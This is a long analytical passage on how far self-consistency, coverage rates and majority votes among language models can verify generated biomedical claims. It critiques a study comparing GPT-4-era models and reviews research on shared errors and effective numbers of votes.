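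The models in that study date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. The causes are also unclear. Tan and colleagues suggest common misconceptions in the training text or biases from later training, but they tested neither explanation.

How often consistent answers are wrong also varies greatly by subject. Ganesh and colleagues tested 16 models on eight sets of questions while changing the structure of the prompt, and called the resulting changes in answers "prompt multiplicity". One of their measures, ambiguity, is the share of questions for which at least two prompts lead to different answers. On the medical set Med-HALT, the open model GPT-NeoX-20B had an ambiguity of 52%, although its accuracy averaged 29% and varied by less than half a percentage point between prompts.

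On TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the same model had an accuracy of 20% and an ambiguity of 23%, so it gave the same answer under every prompt to 77% of the questions. Even if all of its correct answers were among these, it gave the same wrong answer every time to 57% of all questions. A researcher who trusted only the stable answers would have been right about at most 26% of them. For Med-HALT, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 61%.

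This result comes from one old model with low accuracy, and TruthfulQA targets questions that models get wrong. Still, the contrast shows how much the meaning of a stable answer can depend on the questions. Ganesh and colleagues also examined existing hallucination detectors and concluded that these mostly detect consistency, not correctness. For errors that persist under every prompt, they recommend checking against outside knowledge or improving the training data.

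In a list of medical claims, the link between a rare disease and a gene may be a guess that changes from run to run, while an outdated treatment could appear in thousands of old documents and be very stable across runs. Simulated abstracts would be more likely to repeat the outdated treatment than the wrong gene.

### Independent samples with the same wrong answer

In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's samples would agree on a false answer if they did not influence each other. They looked at sets of samples in which the most common answer was wrong. For each question, they used other runs to estimate how often the model chose each answer, then simulated new samples as independent draws with those frequencies.

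For five open models on two benchmarks, the simulation reproduced nearly all of the observed agreement. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and 59% to 78% on AIME, a mathematics competition with open answers. GPT-4.1's samples came from a different procedure than the open models' samples, so the study can't show whether the models or the procedures caused the difference.

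Even when a model's samples are drawn independently, they can agree on a falsehood, because each question has its own most likely wrong answer. For example, if a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, and another wrong answer 10% of the time, a single sample has a 70% chance of being wrong. The most common answer among 50 independent samples has about a 99% chance of being wrong.

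The effect was large in the GPT-4.1 data. On GPQA-Diamond, the most common of 50 answers was wrong in 42% to 60% of the runs. If the model had been equally accurate on every question, with its errors spread over the other options, the expected figure would have been 0.6% or less in three of the four settings and 8.8% in the fourth. The gap exists because some questions are much harder for the model than others, and taking more samples doesn't correct its answers to the hard ones.

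Zhang, Tang and colleagues also measured how well agreement predicted correctness, and found AUROC values between 0.61 and 0.85. They describe agreement as graded evidence that cannot certify an answer, which fairly summarizes the research on both sides. All of these values are better than chance, but even at 0.85, many wrong answers look as convincing as correct ones.

### Measuring the link for each model and field

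The table uses the earlier example to show what such a range would mean for simulated abstracts. In that example, the model has strong links for 60% of true claims and 40% of false ones, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.60. The table varies only these two percentages, so 80% of the claims are still true before any check.

| True claims with a strong link | False claims with a strong link | AUROC of strength | True, given a match | True, given a strong link |
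|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 15% | 0.85 | 93% | 96% |
| 60% | 40% | 0.60 | 85% | 86% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 80% | 80% |
| 40% | 60% | 0.40 | 74% | 73% |

A match is evidence for the claim in the first row, no evidence either way in the third, and a reason to doubt the claim in the last, which could describe a field full of popular misconceptions. A researcher who has only the list and the simulated abstracts can't tell which row applies, because all four could produce similar coverage rates. The rates would be 67%, 55%, 50% and 45%, but changing the number of abstracts or the strength of the links could also produce any of these differences.

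To test whether matched claims are true more often than unmatched ones, someone has to determine which claims are true without using the model. An expert could judge a random sample of 200 matched and 200 unmatched claims, without knowing which were which. At five minutes per claim, this would take about 33 hours. If 169 of the matched and 149 of the unmatched claims were true, the difference would be 10 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 8 points. That would be reasonable evidence that matched claims are more likely to be true, though the size of the difference would remain uncertain.

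Such a measurement could make simulated abstracts useful for quickly ranking the thousands of claims the expert has not read. The measurement would apply only to the model, prompts, number of abstracts and type of association in the sample. A result for well-known drugs would be weak evidence about rare genes, where the model has seen less text and may guess more. A new version of the model would also need a new sample, because training can remove errors that vary between abstracts while leaving those that every abstract repeats.

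## Comparing older and newer models by coverage rate

Hamed and Rocha expect GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to "provide better association coverage than older models", meaning GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. The 2025 results fit that statement as worded, but they don't show that OpenAI's models became more reliable from one generation to the next. A higher coverage rate has many possible causes, and most of them have nothing to do with whether the claims are true.

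### How well the results fit the claim

Each newer model matched more associations than each older one for drugs, genes and symptoms, so the claim holds in all 12 comparisons. These are weaker evidence than 12 independent comparisons would be, because Hamed and colleagues report one set of abstracts per model, and anything that makes a set richer in medical terms can raise all three of its rates. If the order of the four models were random, the two newer ones would take the top two places one time in six.

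Across the two pairs of models, the later release did better in only three of six comparisons of drug, symptom and gene associations. The later GPT-4 Turbo matched more drug and symptom associations than GPT-4 but no gene associations, while GPT-4 matched 15. GPT-4o-mini came out two months after GPT-4o and did better only on genes. Hamed and Rocha rank GPT-4o highest overall and GPT-4o-mini second, although they give gene rates of 1.5% for GPT-4o and 3.7% for GPT-4o-mini.

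Luck in individual abstracts is unlikely to explain the gene results. If GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo had been equally likely to produce each of the 15 matches, the chance that all of them came from GPT-4 would be about one in 33,000. The actual chance is higher because one abstract can produce several matches, but the gap still suggests a systematic difference between the two sets of abstracts.

### Who wrote the associations

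All four models' coverage rates are based on the same lists, so it matters which model wrote those lists. The publications are inconsistent on this point. In the 2025 study, the outline of the program for the symptom list names GPT-4o, but the methods section names all four models as sources of the associations. Hamed and Rocha name GPT-4 in the heading of the step that creates the list, but give GPT-4o as the example in the instructions below it. In a preprint, Hamed and colleagues describe comparing the abstracts with "the original associations", which suggests a single list for each type but doesn't establish which model wrote it.

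In an invented example, models A and B have each learned 1,000 associations, 600 of which they share, and each model's abstracts include 30% of the associations it has learned. If A lists its 1,000 associations, A's abstracts match 300 of them and B's match 180. If B writes the list, the counts are reversed. The model that wrote the list seems two-thirds better, even though both have learned the same number of associations.

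If GPT-4o wrote the 2025 lists, its 14.29% coverage rate for drugs measures agreement with itself, and the other three rates measure agreement with GPT-4o. A model could then score lower for producing different associations, even if they were better.

If GPT-4 wrote the lists, as the protocol's heading suggests, then it produced all 2,625 drug associations when asked for a list but repeated only 10 of them in its abstracts. Its rate of 0.38% could not then be due to a lack of knowledge, at least in the sense of being unable to state the associations.

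If all four models contributed, the effect would depend on how much each wrote, which the study does not report. Authorship also can't fully explain the result. If GPT-4o wrote the gene list, it should have had an advantage there too, but GPT-4o-mini matched more of it.

### Do models do better on tests they wrote?

Several researchers have measured this kind of advantage in benchmarks written by language models. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write tests of mathematics and language understanding, then gave every test to every model. To adjust for difficulty, they divided each model's score by the average score on the same test. They then compared this ratio with the model's ratio on a test written by people.

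A model that scores 5% above average on the human test and 15% above average on its own test has a self-bias of 0.10. The seven models' self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding, so they tended to score higher, relative to average, on their own tests.

Yuan and colleagues considered three causes of the bias: familiar wording, a choice of subjects that suited the model, and errors in the answer key. To isolate the effect of answer-key errors, they kept the human questions and let each model write the answer key. These errors had the largest effect, producing a bias of 0.092 in mathematics and 0.055 in language understanding. Familiar wording and choice of subjects each contributed 0.025 or less. The three contributions add up to more than the total bias, so they overlap.

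If a model writes its own answer key and consistently gets a question wrong, it puts the wrong answer in the key, gives it again during the test, and gets a point. In the coverage test, the list of associations is the answer key. The model that wrote the list is probably the most likely to repeat a false pair from it and so gain a match.

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, compared three models on translation from four languages with little online text, such as Bemba and Aymara, into English. Each model wrote texts in those languages, all three translated them, and the author of the texts then judged the translations. This table gives the average rank of each model's translations, where a lower number is better:

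| Translations by | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model came first on its own test. Claude ranked last in the first two columns, but someone who saw only the final column would conclude that it was the best translator. The coverage study has only one such column because it compares all four models with the same lists.

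The advantage shrank when a separate scoring program judged the translations, so part of it came from models judging their own work. The coverage test avoids that effect because a simple search program does the matching. The advantage also nearly disappeared when the models wrote the source texts in English. Xu and colleagues suggest that models write varied English but repeat their own phrases in languages they handle less well. In Bemba and Aymara, choosing the most varied texts reduced the bias.

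The simulated abstracts are in English, so GPT-4o may have gained little from its own style. The errors in the answer key matter more, since Yuan and colleagues found their effect in ordinary mathematics and language tests. Any advantage also depends on how much the models differ. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports an average similarity of 71% to 82% between different models' answers to open-ended requests. If OpenAI's four models are also very similar, the model that wrote the list has less of an advantage over the others.

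### Variety in the abstracts

A model gets no credit for repeating an association, so its coverage rate depends heavily on how varied its abstracts are. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of variety with 1,100 requests that have many good answers, such as naming a capital city in Africa. They collected ten answers to each request from each of 20 models. Two answers counted as different only if someone who had seen one would still benefit from the other.

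GPT-4o gave 2.88 different answers on average and GPT-4o-mini gave 2.65. The difference is in the same direction as the drug and symptom results, but it is small, and ten short answers are weak evidence about thousands of abstracts. The test did not include GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo.

The results for other companies' models are a stronger reason for caution, because the smaller models gave more varied answers. Llama 3.2 1B gave 6.74 different answers, while Llama 3.1 405B, about 400 times its size, gave 3.20. Among Google's Gemma 2 models, the smallest gave 5.66 and the largest 3.03. A test that rewards variety could therefore rank a weaker model above a stronger one, and a company could lower its model's coverage rate by making the model more predictable.

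Sampling settings also affect how varied a model's text is. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) compares text generated by Pythia, an open model, with its training text. Distinct two-word sequences made up 71% of all two-word sequences in the training text and 58% in the generated text. The share dropped to 55% when the software limited each choice to the most likely tokens. The published steps for the simulated abstracts do not specify the temperature or any such limit.

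The number of abstracts in each response could also have affected the comparison. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin and Fokkens, 2025) found that a model gives more varied answers when it writes several in one response than when it writes the same number separately. If GPT-4o returned 20 abstracts at a time and GPT-4 returned three, GPT-4o would have had an advantage even if both wrote the same number in total.

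### Length, wording and lost abstracts

Hamed and Rocha set a minimum length of 250 words for each abstract but no maximum. Longer abstracts can name more terms, and the number of pairs grows faster than the number of terms. An abstract that named twice as many diseases and twice as many drugs would contain four times as many pairs. The study does not report the average length for each model, so readers can't tell how much of the difference in coverage rates is due to length.

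The number of diseases a model writes about sets an upper limit on its coverage. If the 2,625 drug associations were spread evenly over 500 diseases, a model that wrote about only 100 of those diseases could match at most 525 associations, or 20%. This limit would apply however many abstracts the model wrote and however much it knew about the other 400 diseases.

The order of a gene's names could have caused GPT-4 Turbo's zero for genes. In the sample records, the gene entry for hypertension is "ACE (Angiotensin-Converting Enzyme)", but scientific writers usually put the long name first and the abbreviation in brackets. If the program searched for the whole entry, an abstract with "angiotensin-converting enzyme (ACE)" would not match. A model that always followed the usual style could then score zero for many genes while doing well on drugs. This is only a possibility, since the program may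 have separated the symbol from the long name before searching.

Some abstracts may never have reached the search program. Hamed and Rocha warn that a model can return invalid JSON when asked for associations. The same could happen when it is asked for abstracts. If GPT-4 made more formatting errors than GPT-4o, the program would have had fewer of GPT-4's abstracts to search. A newer model could therefore get a higher coverage rate just by following the formatting instructions better.

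Duplicate identifiers are another possible source of losses. The program stores the abstracts in a Python dictionary, which holds only one entry for each identifier, so if two abstracts share one, the later abstract normally replaces the earlier one without an error message. Hamed and Rocha mark it as critical that identifiers do not overlap, but the model makes them up, as strings of up to five letters and digits. With truly random five-character strings, 5,000 abstracts would contain only about 0.2 repeated pairs on average. If a model often reused strings like "A1B2C", hundreds of abstracts could be overwritten.

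None of these differences alone is likely to explain the whole gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If all drug associations were equally common, GPT-4o would have needed about 40 times as much usable text as GPT-4 to reach its higher rate through quantity alone. But the effects multiply. If GPT-4o had twice as many usable abstracts, twice as many pairs in each, twice the range of diseases, and twice the chance of using the same names as the list, the combined effect could be about 16-fold, which would leave much less of the gap to be explained by the models' knowledge.

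### Comparison with factual benchmarks

An external benchmark can show whether the models' ranking by coverage rate matches their ranking by factual accuracy. OpenAI's SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, and each response is graded as correct, wrong or not attempted. The Decoder reports that GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o-mini 8.6%.

The coverage rates for drugs and symptoms rank the two models in the same order as the number of questions they answered correctly, but the rate for genes reverses that order. GPT-4o answered more than four times as many questions correctly as GPT-4o-mini, but it matched only about twice as many drug and symptom associations and 40% as many gene associations.

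OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* suggests that GPT-4o-mini did worse because smaller models typically have less knowledge of the world. Yet the coverage test ranks GPT-4o-mini far above GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. It matched 201 drug associations, while GPT-4 matched 10. If a difference in knowledge caused this, GPT-4o-mini would need to have far more medical knowledge than GPT-4, a former OpenAI flagship model. Differences in the abstracts are a much more plausible explanation.

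SimpleQA covers general knowledge, including politics, art and sports, so it is weak evidence about medicine. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, the original questions were also selected to be difficult for GPT-4. That selection would partly explain a low score for GPT-4, and the benchmark may therefore exaggerate the progress of later models. Google's revised version, SimpleQA Verified, has 1,000 questions drawn from the same collection.

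Later results show why wrong answers need a separate count. Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web* lists results from December 2025 for models without access to web search. The last two columns are calculated from the first two, on the assumption that both are shares of all questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not answered | Correct among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
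| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 58% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% | 46% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |

OpenAI released o4-mini almost a year after GPT-4o, but o4-mini gave far fewer correct answers. It is also the smaller model, so comparing the two by release date alone would be misleading.

The two smallest models in the table gave almost the same share of correct answers, but gpt-5-thinking-mini gave about a third as many wrong ones and left more than half of the questions unanswered. The drop in wrong answers is a large improvement for someone looking up a drug, but a score based only on correct answers would not show it. The coverage rate has the same weakness because it doesn't count false claims separately.

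The table also lists GPT-4o at 44%, while the earlier report lists it at 38.2%. The two tests may have used different versions of the model or different instructions. A difference of a few points between models is therefore meaningful only if the same researchers tested both in the same way.

To compare the latest Claude, GPT and Gemini models, readers need the same three counts, which they can look for in the models' system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. They also need separate results with and without web search. Without search, the test measures what the model can state from training, as the 2025 lists of associations did. With search, it also measures how well the system finds and reads web pages. A model with little stored knowledge can do well with search, so a rise in that score doesn't show that the model itself knows more.

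### A fairer comparison of four models

A sound comparison would have every model write both a list and a set of abstracts:

1. Each model writes a list of the same length from the same prompt.
2. Each model writes the same number of abstracts, with the same settings and the same number per response. The researcher replaces any that the program can't read and gives each one a new identifier.
3. The researcher cuts all abstracts to the same number of words.
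4. The program searches every set of abstracts for every list and subtracts the coverage rate of the shuffled-pair control.
5. The researcher repeats the whole procedure several times and reports an interval for each result.

This gives a table of 16 coverage rates, with four cases of self-agreement on the diagonal. The numbers here are invented, and the diagonal is in bold:

| Abstracts by | GPT-4's list | GPT-4 Turbo's list | GPT-4o's list | GPT-4o-mini's list |
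|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | **12%** | 6% | 5% | 8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8% | **12%** | 6% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 9% | **13%** | 11% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10% | 9% | 8% | **16%** |

A researcher who used only GPT-4o's list would find that GPT-4o leads GPT-4 by eight percentage points. On the two lists neither model wrote, the lead is three points. The other five points come from GPT-4o's advantage on its own list.

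GPT-4o also leads GPT-4o-mini by five points on the list GPT-4o wrote, but trails it by five on the list GPT-4o-mini wrote. The two models tie on the other two lists. The table therefore supports a difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4, but not between GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

The extra work is small because the program can search the same abstracts for all four lists. The original study already had four sets of abstracts, so a single run would need only three more sets of lists. Hamed and Rocha allow 105 minutes for 1,000 associations of each type, so three models would take a little over five hours.

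To get intervals without generating more abstracts, the researcher could do five separate runs of 1,000 abstracts per model instead of one run of 5,000. If GPT-4o's coverage rates in the five runs were 12%, 13%, 13%, 14% and 15%, the average would be 13.4%, with a 95% interval of about 12.0% to 14.8%. These rates would apply to runs of 1,000 abstracts, and the models could rank differently in larger runs.

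The bootstrap, a common way to calculate intervals, would make the resampled coverage rates too low. It draws new samples from the existing data with replacement, so some abstracts appear several times and others not at all, and the repeats add no new matches. Separate runs avoid this error. Xu and colleagues used the bootstrap for average ranks, where repeats cause no difficulty.

If the newer models still did better on lists they had not written, we could conclude that their abstracts include more of the other models' associations under the same conditions. The abstracts might cover more diseases or use more standard names. A rise on the diagonal, where each model's list is tested against its own abstracts, would mean that the abstracts include more of that list, including any errors.

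Neither result would show that the newer models make fewer false claims, because all four lists can contain falsehoods. To find out, the researcher would need experts to label a sample of each list as true or false, and could then calculate separate coverage rates for the true and false associations. If a newer model included more of the true associations and fewer of the false ones, that would be good evidence of progress. If both rates rose by the same proportion, the newer model would just be mentioning more associations.

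### Repeating the test after the models retire

It may already be too late to run this comparison on the original four models. OpenAI stops accepting requests for a model through its standard programming interface (API) after the model's shutdown date. *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026* (2026), a guide based on the company's documentation as of July, lists GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo among the models due to shut down that year. According to the guide, requests will not switch automatically to a newer model.

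The exact model version also matters. In *Deprecation notice*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, a developer notes that "gpt-4-turbo" is an alias for a version dated April 2024, which was missing from the shutdown list. The 2025 study gives model names without dates. Since a company can point an alias to a new version, two laboratories that request the same name at different times may test different models.

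GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini have stayed available longer than GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but announced no change to the API at that time (OpenAI, 2026). A laboratory with access to only the newer pair could compare those two models with each other, but it couldn't test the claim that they do better than the older pair.

A researcher could test some of the rival explanations without access to the models, because Hamed and colleagues deposited the study's materials in Zenodo, a public archive. The researcher could measure the length of the saved abstracts, count the diseases they mention, look for repeated identifiers, and check how GPT-4 Turbo wrote gene names. If the four sets of abstracts differ widely in size or length, the researcher could compare equal amounts of text to see how much of the newer models' lead remains.

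## Using votes among several models as the check

Hamed and Rocha's protocol goes beyond OpenAI's models by adding a vote among seven open models from five other companies. The models vote on which standard medical term fits each generated symptom, and Hamed and Rocha report that this check reduced hallucination to zero. Outside models could provide some of the independence that a model's own text lacks, but only if their mistakes differ.

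### The seven-model vote

Hamed and Rocha designed the vote for symptoms that exact matching misses, and ran it on a new list of 10,000 generated disease-symptom pairs. For a pair with the symptom "puffy face", it works like this:

1. The program takes the phrase "puffy face" and leaves out the disease.
2. It retrieves the 30 ontology terms closest to the phrase in meaning.
3. It gives the phrase and the 30 terms to a language model, with an instruction to identify the best match.
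4. It repeats this with six other models. The seven are two Gemma models from Google, two Qwen models from Alibaba, and one each from Meta, Microsoft and Mistral.
5. It counts the votes and accepts the term that the most models chose.

The winning term for "puffy face" was "facial edema", the correct medical name. Exact matching could not have found it, because the two phrases have no word in common. A researcher could also search PubMed for "facial edema", which should return far more papers than "puffy face".

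Of the 10,000 symptoms, 76.85% received a term that at least four models voted for, and the other 23.15% received a term with two or three votes. The published code labels the smaller group as having no consensus, but Hamed and Rocha count it as matched too and describe the outcome as "100% semantic match agreement across models".

### How easily votes coincide

Requiring only two matching votes is a very weak check. If seven models each picked one of the 30 terms at random, at least two would pick the same term 53% of the time. Usually only a few of the 30 terms will resemble the phrase, which makes agreement more likely. If the seven models choose among five terms, at least two must agree. A match rate of 100% is therefore close to guaranteed, even if the models guess among the plausible terms.

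Four votes for the same term are harder to get by accident, with a chance of about 0.1% if 30 terms are equally likely and 17% if five are. The actual rate, 76.85%, is much higher, so the models' choices clearly depend on the phrase. The models can still all be wrong, because they all receive the same 30 terms and can't vote for the right one if it is missing.

The seven voters are also not fully independent. When a term wins with two votes, both may come from the Gemma models or both from the Qwen models. Ties favor the models listed first. If three terms have two votes each, the published code accepts the term it encounters first as it goes through its list of models, which starts with the two Gemma models.

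Hamed and Rocha concede that a minority vote is weaker evidence than a majority, and they suggest adding more models until one term has a definite majority. A majority reached this way doesn't show that the winning term is right, because if the models are split between two wrong terms, any odd number of votes will produce a majority for one of them.

### Twenty published matches

Hamed and Rocha drew several random sets of 20 symptoms from the group with two or three votes and published one set in full. They write that the vote "matched correctly according to the semantics of the generated terms". These are eight of the 20:

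| Generated phrase | Winning term | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| pulmonary hemorrhage | bronchopulmonary bleeding | Nearly the same meaning |
| unexplained swelling of lymph nodes | lymphadenopathy | Nearly the same meaning |
| butterfly rash | rash | Correct but less specific |
| copper-colored skin | icteric skin | Wrong, because icteric skin is yellow from jaundice |
| copper deposition | caseation | Wrong, because caseation is a form of tissue death typical of tuberculosis |
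| infectious mononucleosis-like syndrome | Pel-Ebstein fever | Wrong, because this is a recurring fever associated with Hodgkin lymphoma |
| copper glycosylation deficit | memory impairment | The phrase is not a recognized symptom |
| copper-coloredwillappearinjson | darkening of skin | The phrase is garbled |

The first three show that a term can be a good match with only a minority of the votes. The last five are errors. In a sixth error, from the published set, the vote matched "copper dystrophy", which doesn't seem to be an established symptom, to "conjunctival degeneration". It also matched "copper-colored hue of the skin" to "change in skin color", although the phrase means the same as "copper-colored skin". The ontology marks two other winning terms as obsolete, including "obsolete fragile bones".

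If six errors in 20 is typical, about 700 of the 2,315 minority matches are wrong, though the sample is so small that the plausible range is roughly 340 to 1,200. The authors looked up the winning terms and their identifiers in an online ontology browser, which confirms only that the terms exist. They don't report a similar sample for the 7,685 majority matches, so the number of errors among those is unknown.

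The garbled phrase, which apparently contains part of an instruction about the JSON format, is the clearest example of what happened to hallucinations. A hallucination check should reject it, but the vote turned it into a real symptom with a valid identifier. A spell-checker that replaced every unknown string with the nearest dictionary word would also leave no misspellings, but it might change the writer's meaning.

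Whether a model can reject all 30 terms is therefore important. Hamed and Rocha describe a prompt that requests the best match, and they mention no option such as "none of these". If the prompt did include one, it never won the vote, since all 10,000 phrases received a term. A researcher could test whether models reject bad phrases by putting 200 invented ones through the vote. If most of them received four or more votes, "majority verified" would not be evidence that a phrase names a real symptom.

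Adding the option might not be enough, because models may choose it too rarely. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions written and reviewed by people with legal training. The models systematically missed answers such as "none of the above" and tended to choose a concrete, plausible option instead. All 15 got a question about the composition of Congress wrong, apparently for this reason.

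### The name of a symptom and the claim about a disease

Like the exact lookup in an ontology, the vote checks a term but does not test the medical claim. Shuffling all 10,000 diseases would make nearly every pair false, yet the result would still be 76.85% majority matches and no hallucinations.

The published experiment covers only the names of symptoms, but in Binghamton University's *AI without hallucinations* (2026), Hamed says the workflow "can verify anything from a biomedical point of view", including links between diseases and treatments. Checking those links would require asking the models a different question and using a reference that records which drugs treat which diseases.

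Hamed also proposes increasing confidence in the vote by drawing seven models at random from 100 open models, holding a vote, and repeating this many times. Repetition removes the luck of which seven models vote. But if 60 of the 100 models give the same wrong answer and 40 give the right one, a random group of seven has a wrong majority about 72% of the time, and repeating the draw makes the wrong result look more certain.

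### Shared errors in measured votes

Several studies from 2026 have measured how often models make the same mistakes. In the Colombian law test, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would pick the same one only a third of the time.

Manrique and colleagues also took a majority vote among the 15 models. The vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote missed a correct answer that some model had given on 14.1% of them.

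The vote still did better than 11 of the 15 models and about ten percentage points better than their average. It would have helped someone who didn't know which model was best, but anyone with a few hundred graded questions could have identified Gemini and done better by using it alone.

To express the overlap as a number, researchers write down each model's errors as a row of ones and zeros and calculate the correlation between the rows. A correlation of 0 means that one model's errors don't help to predict another's, and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same items. The average correlation r among k voters gives the effective number of votes:

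effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Nine voters count as nine when r = 0 and as one when r = 1. For values in between, the formula gives the number of independent voters whose average error rate would vary from sample to sample as much as the nine voters' does.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this to nine models from seven companies. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct. On the main set of 1,000 pairs, the correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

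The majority was right on 72.0% of these pairs, against 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli simulated models with the same individual error patterns but independent errors, and their majority was right on about 94% of pairs. The simulation allowed for some pairs being harder than others, but only in three broad groups. On two other sets of sentences, the majority vote did worse than the best model, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

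All nine models agreed on 319 of the pairs and were right on 90.9% of those. Equally accurate voters who made their errors independently would almost never have all been wrong together. The task may account for part of this difference, because many of the pairs are ambiguous even to people, and some "errors" are disagreements with a narrow human majority.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) offers a closer comparison with the symptom vote. It made ten judges by giving two different prompts to each of five small open models, one each from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families, the same five that voted on the symptoms. Each judge had to say which of two responses to a request was better. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes the ten judges worth about 3.5 independent ones.

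If the same correlation held for symptoms, the seven votes would be equivalent to about 3.1 independent votes, and even 100 models would be equivalent to fewer than five. This estimate is rough because choosing among 30 medical terms is a different task from comparing two responses. Hossain and colleagues also warn that the effective number of votes measures lost information and does not predict how accurate a majority will be.

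### Choosing voters from different companies

Choosing models that have little in common might reduce shared errors, but the evidence is mixed. Different companies use different training methods, so their models might fail on different items. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shopping, the error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. This supports mixing families, but 21 judges still amounted to only about 2.6 effective votes.

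Among the most capable models, the company that made them seems to have less effect on how many errors they share. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 comparisons, and each was right on 91% to 93%. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. These models, from three companies, shared about as many errors as three versions of Gemini did. In the Colombian law test, models of similar capability also gave similar answers, and Claude Opus's answers were closer to Gemini's than to Claude Sonnet's.

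A likely reason is that strong models already get the easy items right, and the remaining items are difficult or misleading for all of them. Hossain and colleagues tested this by adjusting for how difficult each comparison was for the small open models. The correlation barely changed on one dataset and fell only slightly on another, so the cause is still unclear.

Mixing strong and weak models made the errors more varied. Six frontier models and five small ones together had 3.8 effective votes, compared with 1.9 for the six alone. But the mixed group's majority was right on 91.5% of the comparisons, while GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3% by themselves. Weak models can make a panel more independent by adding errors that the strong ones would not have made.

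Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain this with a formula for two models that judge whether claims are true. If the models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and their errors have correlation r, then the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁ × p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first part is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared errors. Suppose each model accepts 20% of the false claims:

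| Error rate of each model | Correlation | False claims that both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 4.0% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |

Reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 helps a little, but halving the error rate helps much more. Gorbett and colleagues measured these correlations in 15 open models, using simple classifiers trained to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The average was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the share of false claims that both accepted from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, even though the correlation fell.

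They also compared the models' written verdicts. For some pairs of models, as many as 37% of the claims that both accepted were false. That share depends partly on how many false claims a test contains, so it can't be applied to a list of medical associations. But it shows that two votes, the minimum in the symptom experiment, can be weak evidence even when neither model has seen the other's answer.

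### Where consensus works well

Other experiments give a much better picture of voting. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had Qwen3-235B write 12 solutions to each problem and compared several ways of choosing among them. One was to take Qwen's most common answer. Another was to have four models from different companies each solve the problem once, without seeing the 12 solutions, and use their most common answer to choose.

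On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, repeated answers from the single model led to the right choice 36.7% of the time, and the model's scores of its own solutions did so 30.0% of the time. The four-model vote was right 56.7% of the time, the maximum possible because none of the 12 solutions to each remaining problem was correct. Thirty problems is a small sample, but the vote also beat the single model's most common answer by seven percentage points on 674 olympiad problems.

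Liu then compared the vote with four verifiers, models trained specifically to score solutions. On 500 mathematics problems, the vote chose correctly 96.6% of the time and the verifiers between 92.8% and 95.6%, though the vote's lead over the best verifier was too small to be reliable. On graduate-level science questions, the vote was right 35.9% of the time and the verifiers at most 32.3%. The vote needed no training data, which makes it useful for subjects that have no verifier.

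These results don't contradict the studies of shared error, because the success of a vote depends on whether the models that are wrong agree with each other. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999. Models that make different mistakes will usually reach different numbers, so the correct answer can win even if only two of the four models find it. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong options, and one often looks more attractive than the rest, so models that are wrong are more likely to choose the same answer.

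In its simplest form, Liu's model of this process gives the probability that all M voters agree on the same wrong answer:

P(all M are wrong) × s^M

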